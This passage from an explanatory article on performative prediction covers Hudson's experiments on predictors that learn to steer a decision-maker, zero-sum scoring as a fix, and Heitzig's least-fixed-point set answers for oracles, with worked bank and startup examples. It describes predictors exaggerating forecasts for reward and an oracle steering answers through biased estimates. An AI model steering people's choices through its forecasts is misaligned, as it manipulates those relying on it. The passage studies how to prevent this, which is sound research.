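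The experiments used a small artificial problem with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with high predicted value. Hudson deliberately let training exploit the effect of the predictions on the decision. Models trained with ordinary scores became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving.

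Hudson then tried to correct models that had already learned to steer. Making two different predictions from the same model compete corrected them faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering. Hudson suggests this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they don't, a predictor can again benefit from steering the decision. Suppose one predictor knows for certain whether product B will succeed, while its rival can only say 50%, and both know that A has a 50% chance. The informed predictor would gain 0.25 if the company launched B and nothing if it launched A, so it has a reason to exaggerate B's chance of success even when it knows that B will fail. The false report would make it less accurate, but a modest exaggeration might still be worthwhile. In Hudson's experiments, the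 competing predictions differed only through random changes to one network, a much smaller difference in information.

The list of options must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying what to order. A forecast that the professor will not enjoy the meal could lead the professor to order something cheap, which would help make the forecast come true. More detail means more options, but a decision-maker can search them by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

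### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's announcements influence events, and tries to remove the oracle's choice among possible announcements. A fixed rule determines the set of probabilities that the oracle announces.

Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it gives no answer. If we require only that f(C) belong to C, the oracle would still have to choose between {0.1} and {0.9} for the startup, since both meet the requirement and neither contains the other. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 also meets it, for any question.

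Heitzig's condition is stronger:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ is any subset of the announced set C, including the empty set and C itself, because a reader may narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. The condition requires that C contain every outcome that could result when a reader acts on some C′, and no others.

The right-hand side can be treated as an operator, a rule F that turns one set into another. A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one, so enlarging C never shrinks F(C). By a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, such an operator has a least fixed point, the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and the oracle announces that set. The theorem does not require continuity, so an answer exists even for the epidemic, where it is the set {0, 1}.

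To compute the answer for the bank, suppose that 30% of borrowers default if there is no forecast, and that the bank acts on the highest value named. Then f(∅) = 0.30 and f(C) = 0.30 + 0.25 × (highest value in C). We start with the empty set and keep adding the results:

| Set so far | New result |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.375 |
| 0.30, 0.375 | 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.394 |
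| 0.30, 0.375, 0.394 | 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.394 = 0.398 |

These are the same numbers that the bank reached by retraining, and they approach 0.40. If we allow only intervals as answers, the least fixed point also includes the numbers in between, so it is the interval from 0.30 to 0.40. If the bank acts on a prediction of 0.40, 40% of borrowers default, and if it acts on 0.30, 37.5% do. No smaller interval would work, because the interval must contain 0.30, the result of giving no answer, and therefore 0.375 and every later number in the sequence.

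If the oracle rounds its intervals outward to two decimal places, the calculation ends after a few steps. The upper end goes from 0.30 to 0.38 to 0.40 and stays there.

The lower end of the interval is what a counterfactual oracle would announce, and the upper end is the self-consistent forecast. Heitzig proves that the answer always runs between these two numbers if a higher single forecast never lowers the probability of the event, and if announcing a range never produces a result outside the range of results from announcing its members individually. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the upper end is the one that retraining would reach from the no-answer baseline.

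The startup's baseline is 0.40. Under the same conditions, repeated forecasts fall from there to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.10, so the answer is the interval from 0.10 to 0.40. This interval leaves out 0.80 and 0.90, although both would come true. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-consistent forecast, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. The wider interval treats all these forecasts alike but gives the founder very little information.

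The smaller answer can depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.79, the interval would be 0.10 to 0.79, and with a baseline of 0.81, it would be 0.81 to 0.90. A small error in estimating what would happen without a forecast could therefore change the answer from pessimistic to optimistic.

In Heitzig's simulation, where the conditions fail, ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest answer ran from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points up to 0.40.

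The most serious difficulty is that the oracle has to know f for every set it might announce. Only the set it announces is followed by an outcome, so most of its estimates of f cannot be checked. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The rule removes the oracle's choice among correct answers, but an oracle with a biased model of how people react could follow the rule exactly and still steer the answer through its estimates of f.

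### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs | What someone still has to choose | Answer for the bank's loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration algorithm | Outcomes of many announcements | The starting point and the tests to pass | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual oracle | Outcomes in cases where nobody reads the answer | What else people may read in those cases | 0.30 |
| Conditional forecasts | Every path by which the forecast acts, and a safe scoring method | The decision | 0.30 at the standard interest rate, 0.40 at the rate set for q = 0.40 |
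| Zero-sum scoring | Predictors with the same information, and a detailed list of decisions | The decision | The same as for conditional forecasts |
| Least fixed point on sets | The reaction to every possible announcement | The kind of set, and which value in it to act on | 0.30 to 0.40 |

Conditional forecasts are the most useful to the bank because it sets the interest rate itself. They show that the standard rate leads to fewer defaults, which a forecast of either 0.30 or 0.40 alone would not show. They also leave the decision with people who can be held responsible for it.

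The founder's problem is harder because the answer affects the outcome through many people's decisions, which nobody could fully list in advance. A set is better suited here, but it requires the most knowledge of how people would react. Heitzig suggests that the surrounding program in the Scientist AI design could use the least fixed point to choose among self-consistent answers. The program could also prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm, but for the startup the two criteria could select different answers. If failure is the harm, the lowest-harm criterion selects 0.9, which the smallest set leaves out.
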